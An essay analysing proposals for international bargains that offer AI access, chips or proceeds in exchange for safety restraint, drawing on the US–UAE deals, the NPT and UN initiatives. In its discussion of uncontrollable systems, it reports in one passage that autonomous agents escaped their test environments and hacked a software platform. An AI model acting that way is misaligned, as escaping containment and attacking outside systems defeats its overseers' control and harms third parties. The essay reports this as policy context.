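# Offering access to AI in exchange for restraint: proposals for an international bargain

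## What the bargain offers and what it asks

Under several proposals for governing AI internationally, countries that have advanced AI would share it, or the money it makes, with countries that accept limits on their own conduct. Those limits might be safety rules, controls on who else gets the technology, or a promise not to build certain systems. The proposals mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because few countries have it. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) put only the United States and China firmly in that group as of January 2025.

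The arrangement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates is the closest thing to a working example. The Emirates had money to spend on AI, but their ties to China had limited their access to American chips under President Biden, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading Emirati AI company. The two firms signed a binding agreement, described by Chavez (2025) in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, to obey American export-control law, raise security standards and keep the technology from leaking to others. The agreement also provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. In September 2024 the U.S. government approved a shipment of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates.

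The two governments made a much larger deal in 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a planned five-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt. The White House announced that, in return, the Emirates would bring their national security regulations closer to America's and protect American technology from diversion. At a working-group meeting in March 2026, American officials called their commitments "ironclad" and tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted export-control category, as the UAE Embassy notes in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

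So the United States did get something in return for access, but it was mostly distance from China and control over where American hardware ends up, which have little to do with how safely anyone builds AI. The proposals for a safety bargain would also offer access, but in exchange for restraint in developing AI.

### The nuclear model

The idea of exchanging access for restraint comes from nuclear diplomacy. One precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is a well-known AI version of that programme. The precedent with a legal text is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

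The treaty, which the United Nations disarmament office publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, sorts its members by date. A state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and every other member does not. Four articles carry the exchange:

- Under Article II, the states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, acquire them or seek help in making them.
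- Under Article III, the same states accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspections cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, including material they produced themselves. No member may supply such material or the specialised equipment for it to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under inspection.
- Article IV preserves every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as the member keeps its promises about weapons. All members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.
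- Article VI commits every member, the nuclear powers included, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The non-nuclear states therefore receive two things for their restraint, technology now and disarmament later. People disagree about which matters more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) records Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, describing the core of the bargain as a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a commitment by their owners to give them up eventually. That description leaves out peaceful technology. An AI agreement that offered only chips and model access would copy Article IV and omit Article VI, and a government that shares Axworthy's reading might well think the more valuable part was missing.

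Some of the promises are also much more precise than others. Article II forbids specific acts, and inspectors check for them. Articles IV and VI oblige members to "facilitate" exchange and "pursue negotiations", but they set no amounts or deadlines and appoint nobody to judge whether a member has done enough. Anyone drafting an AI equivalent would have to decide whether to repeat that imbalance.

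### What a country can share

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as any effort to support or speed up international access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI. They divide it into development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. In a bargain, it matters considerably how easily the giver can take each of these back.

Development resources are what a country needs to make or adapt AI itself: computing power (compute), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Chips such as those for the Emirates are hard to retrieve once delivered, though the United States can refuse further shipments. This may help to explain why, under the plan Chavez reports, about 400,000 of up to 500,000 advanced chips a year would go to American companies operating in the Emirates and only 100,000 to G42. Compute rented over the internet is easier to withdraw,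 since the provider can cut off the customer. Skills and knowledge of training methods are the hardest to withdraw, because people keep what they have learned.

Access to systems varies even more. The owner of a model can end access within hours if users reach it through an API, a connection to software that stays on the owner's computers. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). Once a developer has released a model for download,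 neither the developer nor a government can withdraw the copies. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded such models, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Private companies own the models, so a government that promised access in a treaty would be promising something it does not own. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the White House was deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the White House called the companies' participation voluntary. This episode and the June order show that a government can block access. Neither shows whether a government can make a company serve foreign customers it would rather not serve, for years and at a price they can afford.

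Financial proceeds are the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend them on AI or anything else. The example Dennis and colleagues discuss most is the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to donate part of their profits above some very high threshold. The giver can't take back money already paid, but can always stop paying. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop that model to attract investment. Governments also have a poor record of giving, with only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeding the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

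A giver prefers benefits it can withdraw, because it would use the threat of withdrawal to punish a broken promise. The same threat gives a recipient a reason not to sign if its hospitals or tax office depend on a foreign model.

### What a country can ask for in return

The lightest form of restraint is to adopt safety regulation, such as common standards, monitoring of risks and reporting to other governments. The leading states would want this from almost every country, including those with small AI industries, because an accident or an AI-assisted attack can cross borders. Dennis and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which all states may gain if all comply, but each has some reason to ignore the rules or stay out, particularly if it fears that joining would hold back its own industry. Access to AI is meant to give states more reason to join and comply.

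Stopping the spread of dangerous systems depends on the countries that the technology passes through. Some make chips or the machines used to produce them. The United States has had to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to enforce its controls on exports to China. Other countries, such as the Emirates, host data centres full of imported hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict the supply of the most advanced chips to states outside it. A country with neither chips nor models has nothing to pass on, so its promise not to spread them is worth little until somebody supplies it with them.

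A promise not to race to build dangerous systems matters only if the state making it could plausibly build them. The offer compensates such a state for giving up its chance of winning. Dennis and colleagues argue that if the leader credibly commits to sharing the gains, the laggard (the state that is behind) may do better by cutting its own investment and taking its share than by gambling on a winner-takes-all race. Suppose a laggard thinks it has a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 100, and racing costs 10. Its expected gain from racing is 10, so any share worth more than 10 is the better deal, provided the laggard receives it. This calculation leaves out national pride and military fear, which may well count for more than the money.

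The most far-reaching version of the bargain would also bind the countries that lead in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft treaty language meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far exceeds human abilities. China or the United States would give up a great deal by signing such a treaty, while a country with no frontier laboratory would give up almost nothing today. This is a problem for the whole idea, because the states whose restraint matters most already have their own AI and are therefore the least tempted by access to it.

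### Conditions and safeguards

Many documents promise both wider access to AI and safety without proposing a bargain. A bargain includes a condition, which is a promise of restraint that a country must make and keep to receive the benefit. A safeguard is a precaution attached to the shared system itself, and it requires nothing else of the recipient. For example, a company that offers its model through an API can limit how far customers modify it and can refuse harmful requests. A cloud provider can check what kind of computation its customers are running to make sure that nobody trains a high-risk model on shared chips. Both can apply these safeguards to customers in a country that has made no promise of restraint.

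A rough way to tell a condition from a safeguard is to check whether the obligation covers anything the giver did not supply. By that test, the Emirati deal contains both. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a set of safeguards, since it appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres and not G42's projects on other technology. The audits and outside checks that Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, lists in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* are also safeguards, because they apply to organisations that acquire regulated American technology. A commitment to align national security regulations extends well beyond the supplied technology and looks like a condition.

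G42 also removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms. Chavez describes these as voluntary decisions that went beyond the agreement and were made under geopolitical influence. The prospect of access seems to have led G42 to accept limits that no published clause required.

The nuclear term "safeguards" can mislead here because in the NPT it means the IAEA's inspections. Those cover everything nuclear in a country's peaceful programme, so accepting them is a condition in the AI sense. AI safeguards also have a drawback for the recipient. Monitoring built into shared chips lets outsiders see what a country does with them, which Dennis and colleagues count as a threat to its autonomy.

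### Why share at all

Whether a proposal includes a condition depends largely on why its supporters want to share. Dennis and colleagues find three motives.

One aim of sharing AI is economic growth in poorer countries. A year of ChatGPT at $20 a month costs at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Making access conditional on restraint would work against this aim, because it would shut out people whose governments declined to sign.

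Another purpose of sharing is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Conditions can defeat this purpose outright. For example, Dennis and colleagues describe a deal that bars the recipient from developing competing models, which would deepen the dependence that sharing was supposed to reduce.

Restraint is a condition of sharing only under the geopolitical motive, and only for some of the aims it covers. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis include under this heading the idea of making benefits "conditional on adopting common governance frameworks", along with the hope of calming a race by making it less damaging to lose. Both call for restraint, but the other geopolitical aims do not. A state may share defensive tools simply because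 its neighbours' security protects its own, much as the United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit. It may also share to win allies and markets, in which case it expects loyalty in return. Loyalty can include help in keeping chips from a rival, which is roughly what Washington obtained in Abu Dhabi.

People who favour access for its own sake and people who favour it as an inducement can support the same shipment of chips but disagree about whether it should come with conditions. The argument for conditions is that states otherwise have too little reason to accept common rules. One objection is that they can be coercive. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could put new controls on technology that would have spread through the market anyway, then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions.

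Another dispute is whether either side would keep its part of the bargain. A recipient could take the chips and neglect the rules. The giver could withdraw access for its own reasons. In June 2026, foreign users of Fable 5 lost access under an order that followed a security concern about the model, although no country had broken a promise.

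## Proposals that make access a reward for restraint

The case for attaching a price to AI access rests on the collective action problem that safety rules create, since a country bears their full cost but shares their benefits with everyone else. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that opponents of AI regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and that the pressure may grow as AI improves. States face a similar problem with superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence.)

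Suppose that a country loses 5 units of benefit by adopting strict rules, and that its rules make each of twenty countries, including itself, safer by an amount worth 1 unit. The twenty countries together gain 20, but the country itself gains only 1, so it does better without the rules, whatever the other nineteen do. If a leading state then offers its AI only to countries that adopt the rules, and access is worth more than 4 units to the country, adopting them becomes the better choice.

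The leading state gains only 1 from one more country's compliance, so it will offer access only if it loses less than that by doing so. This is a reason to offer AI, since some of its benefits cost very little to extend to another user. Chips are less suitable, because giving a chip to one country leaves one fewer for the others. The recipient must also have no other way to get what is offered, so a model that anyone can download is no inducement.

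### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues, a group that included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sketch four possible international institutions. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership between governments and companies. It would buy access to advanced AI from its developers, or pay for new systems, and distribute the technology internationally. One model for it is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries. Another is the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a country can buy if its usual supply fails.

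The Collaborative's main aim is to help societies that the market serves badly. A commercial model may work poorly in a country's languages, reflect foreign values or cost too much. Its owner may also limit access to protect trade secrets, which can stop local developers from building useful applications on it. The Collaborative could negotiate better prices, commission more suitable systems and help with education and infrastructure. None of this requires restraint from the recipient. Ho and colleagues aren't sure that it would do more for poor countries than other development programmes, because the obstacles are much more fundamental than a lack of access.

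The bargain is introduced with the words "more speculatively". A state would receive membership of the Collaborative and use of its safe technology. In return, it would join a governance regime, under which it might enact stricter regulation or restrict its development of military AI. The proposal doesn't specify how much technology a state would receive in exchange for how much restraint. Limits on military AI are a far bigger concession than testing rules for companies, and the same package seems unlikely to secure both.

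The Collaborative might also reduce the pressure to race without any bargain. If a neutral group of countries had powerful AI of its own, a state that fell behind its rival would have less to fear. This depends on the group having the technology, so the Collaborative has a reason to share it generously with members.

Access could instead depend on taking part in a separate body. Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help governments implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Because states might stay out, Ho and colleagues suggest reserving access to AI, possibly from the Collaborative, or to compute for those that take part. This would put some pressure on states to join because a few countries dominate cloud computing and the chip supply chain. With two bodies, the Collaborative could also supply some tools, such as translation,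 to poor countries unconditionally, while providing the most capable systems only to participants in the standards regime.

Some states may need no reward. Ho and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many countries that aren't full members follow its standards because they think doing so is in their own interest. The example is imperfect because the Task Force also publishes "black" and "grey" lists of countries with weak controls, and countries comply partly to stay off them.

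### Trade penalties, joint development and coalitions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) rely mainly on the threat of lost trade. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, after checking that each had adopted international safety standards and could enforce them. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

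Aviation already works roughly this way. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so an airline that wants to fly to the largest markets needs a competent regulator at home.

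Carrying out the threat to restrict trade is costly, so each member of an agreement would usually prefer to leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a requirement for certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own certificate. They admit that this version would take more political will to start and could unravel if one large market left.

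They also cite research in which treaties with a trade component were much more likely to produce their intended effects. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe the same research as finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This is fairly weak support for the design, because a treaty about trade differs from a safety treaty that uses trade as a punishment.

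The penalty would also affect some countries more than others. An import ban matters to a country that exports AI products or goods made with AI. A country that exports neither would notice only the export controls. Trager and colleagues do offer such countries a benefit, since the organisation could monitor local firms for governments that lack the staff to do so. They also want this organisation or another to share safe AI technology, but they rely on market access for enforcement.

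*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would apply a similar test to hardware. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. Ordinary members would then get chips but still depend on others for the most advanced models.

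Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, ask for restraint from the leaders too. An international institution would have the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a threshold, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a computation. Members would also deny advanced chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. In return, members would share whatever the institution produced, and states with no frontier company would gain some influence over the direction of AI.

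Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific breakthroughs, such as advances in medicine or extensions of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. They point out that sharing such knowledge with one more country costs little or nothing, which makes it a good thing to offer in a bargain. If the institution later managed to build safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains.

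A country that could otherwise compete would have to stop its own advanced development on joining, but the larger reward might come decades later or never, because the institution would halt its work whenever it couldn't show that its systems were safe. Non-nuclear members of the NPT have similarly waited decades for the nuclear powers to disarm. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave political feasibility aside.

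Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies offer the benefits of AI to states that stop competing with the coalition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists the essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". The restraint would protect the coalition's lead, and it would make AI development safer only if the coalition used that lead to be careful. China would have to accept second place.

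In a more modest trade, the United States could let allied governments use unreleased models under supervision, and the allies could in return take steps at home to stop weaponised AI from spreading. Allies have less reason to distrust such an offer, but Washington also has the least need for their restraint. A rival capable of building frontier AI would probably want more than supervised use of somebody else's model, because it would be giving up a source of power. It might well demand a say in how the leading country uses its own systems.

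| Proposal | Who makes the offer | What a participating state receives | What it does in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and AI companies in partnership | Membership and safe AI technology | Regulates more strictly or limits military AI |
| International AI Organization | States that take part in certification | Trade in AI products, chips and other inputs | Enforces common safety standards |
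| Secure Chips Agreement | States that supply advanced chips | The right to import those chips | Runs a certified system of regulation |
| MAGIC | All members, through one joint developer | Scientific results and later a share of the economic gains | Bans advanced AI development elsewhere |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies that lead in AI | The benefits of AI | Stops competing with the coalition |

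### What the draft treaties promise

Treaty drafts so far are much more exact about the restraint they require than about the benefits they offer. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require regulation of those above 10²¹. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold.

The article on benefits is a single sentence in which each member "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. It doesn't require any member to supply anything in particular, and because the benefits would go to the whole world, a state could receive them without signing. The NPT's article on peaceful technology is also vague, but it does tie the benefit to the promise of restraint.

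In a 2025 review of proposals for safety agreements, Scholefield and colleagues found suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. They also discuss joint research, benefit sharing and trade as ways to attract members, and consider the last two the most promising. The treaty they recommend has provisions for thresholds, audits, checks on cloud customers and inspections, but none for benefit sharing or trade incentives.

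One way around the difficulty is a framework convention, in which states agree on general aims first and negotiate detailed protocols later, as they do under the United Nations climate convention. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for an AI convention that would cover both safety and benefit sharing. A convention would be easier to sign because it settles less. But leading states could then negotiate the safety protocol quickly and the benefits protocol slowly, unless the text made each depend on the other.

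MIRI's draft, which reappeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, has the most precise restrictions of the texts discussed here. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The members of the draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget.

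Under Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them, and members would deny such chips to everyone else. This gives states a powerful reason to join, since the basic reward for signing is permission to keep using advanced hardware under inspection. The paper also suggests encouraging states with "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", but it doesn't specify a supplier or an amount, and it turns to economic sanctions in the next sentence.

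MIRI's team expects most countries to join once they understand the danger, with some help from American and Chinese influence. If that is right, the benefits hardly matter. But a government that remained unconvinced of the danger would have to judge the offer by its benefits, and so far it contains little that is specific. This is understandable, because a researcher can propose a compute threshold without anyone's permission, while a promise of chips or model access commits a particular government or company to provide them.

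### When the reward is itself dangerous

The main objection to all these offers is that the most valuable systems are also the most dangerous to share. Advanced AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model that helps a health ministry design drugs may also help someone design a toxin. Ho and colleagues worry in particular about systems that protect against dangerous AI, because engineers would probably build them from very capable general-purpose models.

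The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. A fuel bank can supply uranium enriched enough for a power station but not for a bomb, and inspectors can look for the further work needed to turn it into weapons material. General-purpose models have no equally clear dividing line. They are also easier to copy than uranium. Trager and colleagues note that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating it, so many groups that could not build a model could use a stolen one. Shared institutions can also leak secrets. States are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets, and Trager and colleagues warn that countries with less advanced AI may try the same with an AI agency.

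Ho and colleagues reply that the Collaborative would need a clear mandate and members who understood the risks of its models. It would restrict the movement of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run a model, and control how it distributed its systems. It might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that had already joined a governance regime.

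Guarding the weights helps prevent theft, but it doesn't stop a member government from misusing a system it is entitled to use. Filters and monitoring would catch some of this misuse. Excluding states under suspicion would make the Collaborative safer, but it would also leave out some of the states whose restraint is most valuable. Admitting only states that have joined a governance regime is a neater solution, because the promise a state makes to gain access also makes its access less dangerous. This still depends on the promise being sincere, and a state that had hidden its intentions could keep any weights or technical knowledge it had acquired.

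A supplier can also reduce the danger by sharing only a model for one specialised task or an older general model, or by running the model on its own computers and limiting how much each country uses it. Each of these steps makes the offer less attractive. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models from the frontier of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. If a model is old enough to share safely, the recipient may therefore be able to get it without promising anything.

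MAGIC avoids part of the problem by sharing results instead of the systems that produced them. A cancer drug is useful to a country without access to the model behind it, and is difficult to turn against anyone. But even safety research can be risky to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller and more controllable model. If it leaked, other developers might apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting the institution's research before sharing it, even with member states.

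Ho and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Collaborative is viable. They think it depends on whether members can pursue technology powerful enough to improve international stability while preventing its spread. This is less difficult when the bargain asks for less restraint. A country that only has to adopt safety rules might accept medicines, translation tools or money, which are hard to turn into weapons. A country that gives up its own frontier programme would probably want something closer to what it gave up.

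## Proposals that share AI without asking for restraint

Most countries have no frontier AI programme to give up. They did little to create the risks that a safety bargain would address, and few helped write the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, 2024) examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. The G7 members had all joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

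If these countries must accept limits to get access, they bear the burden of a danger that others created and mostly profit from. The Advisory Body, a group of experts chosen by the UN Secretary-General, wrote that advanced economies have both the capability and a "duty" to help others build AI capacity. It also said it was deeply unfair to leave governance to a few developers and their host countries while everyone else lives with the effects. The global nature of the risks doesn't fully answer this objection, because a country can have good reasons to adopt safety rules without owing them to anyone in exchange for a tool such as translation software.

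Another argument for helping first is practical, since a government can't enforce rules on AI if nobody who works for it can test a model. The Advisory Body compared this to climate change, where poorer countries need assistance before they can join the common effort. On this view, a country needs capacity building (help with skills, data, infrastructure and institutions) before it can regulate AI, so regulation shouldn't be a condition of receiving that help.

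### The UN's network and fund

The Advisory Body recommended a capacity development network and a global fund for AI. The network would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. Public officials would learn how to govern AI. Researchers and social entrepreneurs with local projects would get trainers, data, time on shared computers, and access to "sandboxes", controlled settings for testing a system. The network would also offer online courses, and fellowships at universities and technology companies.

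The fund would pay for part of this. It would collect money and in-kind gifts, such as computing time, from public and private donors and use them to help countries that can't get these things any other way. The Advisory Body envisaged enough computing power to train small and medium-sized models (to teach farmers in their own language, for instance) or to adapt models that are already public. The fund would not guarantee the computing power that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire".

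Neither recommendation makes help depend on restraint. The fund could build security and safety tests into its infrastructure for everybody to use, but as safeguards rather than conditions for receiving help. The Advisory Body also hoped the fund would give countries with different regulations a reason to develop common templates for governing AI, but it proposed no penalty for ignoring them.

The Advisory Body did mention a bargain when it discussed a future international AI agency. If governments ever needed enforceable "red lines", it said, they might commit to pooling research resources and sharing benefits "as part of the bargain". It cited the IAEA as a model but did not recommend creating an AI agency. In its consultations, it found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new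 organisation. It listed developments that might change this, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems and signs of superintelligence, and warned that a response could come too late if governments waited for the threat to emerge.

The prospect of uncontrollable systems now seems less remote. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI described how autonomous agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by NYU's Center on International Cooperation. That month the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agency with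 enforcement powers would be a form of global governance, so the United States, the leading AI state, seems no keener on one than governments were in 2024.

### What exists by late 2026

The network now exists, but the fund still appears to be a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out a plan for it in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions and, over two to four years, help the least-equipped countries acquire a minimum of skills, computing, data and models. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, but large technology companies might also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions.

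Under the plan, some payments could depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. For example, a country might have to complete a national AI strategy before it received the next instalment. Such a condition would require the country to do more with AI rather than to show restraint.

In February 2026 Guterres was still calling for the $3 billion fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In May CCG and GNI (2026), two groups that work on technology policy and rights, urged the UN to "take forward" the fund as one of several existing proposals.

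The network is further along. Its members founded it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), an account by one of the founding members. They come from 19 countries and organisations, and plan to create a common curriculum, widen the use of open computing and data infrastructure, and exchange researchers. Institutions from China, Senegal and India led the preparations, and Fudan's own centre led the planning of the temporary secretariat and the drafting of the rules. The signatories that Fudan names include institutions from Brazil, Germany, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but none from the United States. With these members, the network can probably teach and share data, but it has no obvious way to supply American frontier models.

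The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every member state, met in Geneva in the same week. Its co-chairs published their summary on 8 September, and the next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026)). The co-chairs saw growing agreement that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", in the words of UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This complicates proposals to trade access for restraint, because it suggests that many governments want more than permission to use somebody else's model. The Dialogue can't supply access or capacity. Its next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings, which would fall short of a treaty.

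### Dependence and unequal terms

Conditions can also tie a country to its supplier. Besides bans on competing models, Dennis and colleagues mention contracts that require the recipient to use only the supplier's cloud services. They cite a precedent from climate policy, the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which many technology transfers came with restrictive intellectual property clauses. Recipients then struggled to adapt the green technology to local needs.

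A country could reasonably accept inspection of very large training runs and still refuse a ban on developing models that compete with the supplier's. But a supplier can present such a ban as a safety measure, and a government with few AI specialists may not be able to tell whether it is one.

Suppliers can also break their promises. Dennis and colleagues warn that if a country has planned around promised access and the supplier suddenly withdraws it, the country may end up more vulnerable than it was before the offer. This is a good argument against depending on a foreign supplier, but a weaker one against attaching conditions to access. A supplier that gives access without conditions has promised less, and can stop without accusing anyone of a breach. A written bargain that lists the grounds for withdrawal might be safer for the recipient. Benefits that the recipient can keep, such as trained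 staff, local data or a downloaded model, protect it best, and the UN network mostly offers these.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more concerned with who sets the terms. They write on behalf of what they call the Global Majority, roughly the countries outside the rich West. They draw a warning from global health, where these countries have provided genetic resources for research but have usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. An AI bargain could likewise leave the weaker side without the promised benefits if it has to deliver first.

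Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the rivalry between the United States and China to make this worse by turning AI sharing into a form of soft power, like foreign aid but with fewer alternative donors. They think fairness barely influences decisions, so recipients need bargaining strength. India has some because it is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important growth market for Google. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India might demand access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. Hardly any other developing country could do this alone, so they want research on regional alliances that might let smaller markets negotiate together.

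### What suppliers would get

The main objection to these proposals is that somebody has to pay for them. In 2024 the US government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for capacity building and wider access, according to Dennis and colleagues. That is a tenth of the lowest figure for the UN fund. Governments may give more if they expect allies, customers or safer conduct in return, but an unconditional fund can't guarantee any of these. Guterres called the spending an investment in shared prosperity because poor countries would become new markets. That argument may persuade companies, but a single donor has little reason to pay for markets that its competitors can enter too.

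An unconditional offer also does little to reduce shared risks. A country could send officials to a UN centre, train a model on subsidised computers and adopt no safety rules. The fairness argument is also weaker here, because a country that receives a powerful system may become a source of risk even if it did not help create the technology.

How much this matters depends on the AI being shared. A small model for farmers is unlikely to endanger anyone abroad, so it would be odd to demand a treaty commitment in return. The case for demanding one is much stronger for a frontier model with serious hacking ability. The UN proposals mostly concern systems of the first kind.

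*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from an Oxford project, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

This definition uses the word "conditions" but doesn't settle whether a recipient has to promise anything. A supplier could use safeguards to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, either by leaving them out of what it shares or by monitoring how people use it. Or it could set a condition, requiring a country to enact export controls or give up certain research before receiving anything. The emphasis on fair distribution fits safeguards better, since conditions would leave some people out. But non-proliferation usually requires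 governments to act, and a supplier's filters can't stop a country from spreading systems it got elsewhere.

### How much the threat to withhold is worth

Placing a condition on access to AI works only if the supplier can credibly refuse access and the recipient would be worse off without it. In 2026, two groups of suppliers were making rather different offers.

On 17 June Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, and invited every country to join. China was also offering cheap or free models. At the same time, the G7 summit was ending in France, where leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models (Stan 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). China's World AI Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance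 as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills 2026).

It is less clear what either side wants in return. Wang's invitation did not explicitly require political alignment, but China may still expect diplomatic support, as any power that shares AI to win allies would. The G7's phrase implies such a requirement without specifying what a country must do to meet it. The Emirati deal is probably the best guide to American terms. In that deal, Washington asked for security rules and protection against diversion of its technology. Neither offer is known to require a country to limit its own dangerous AI development.

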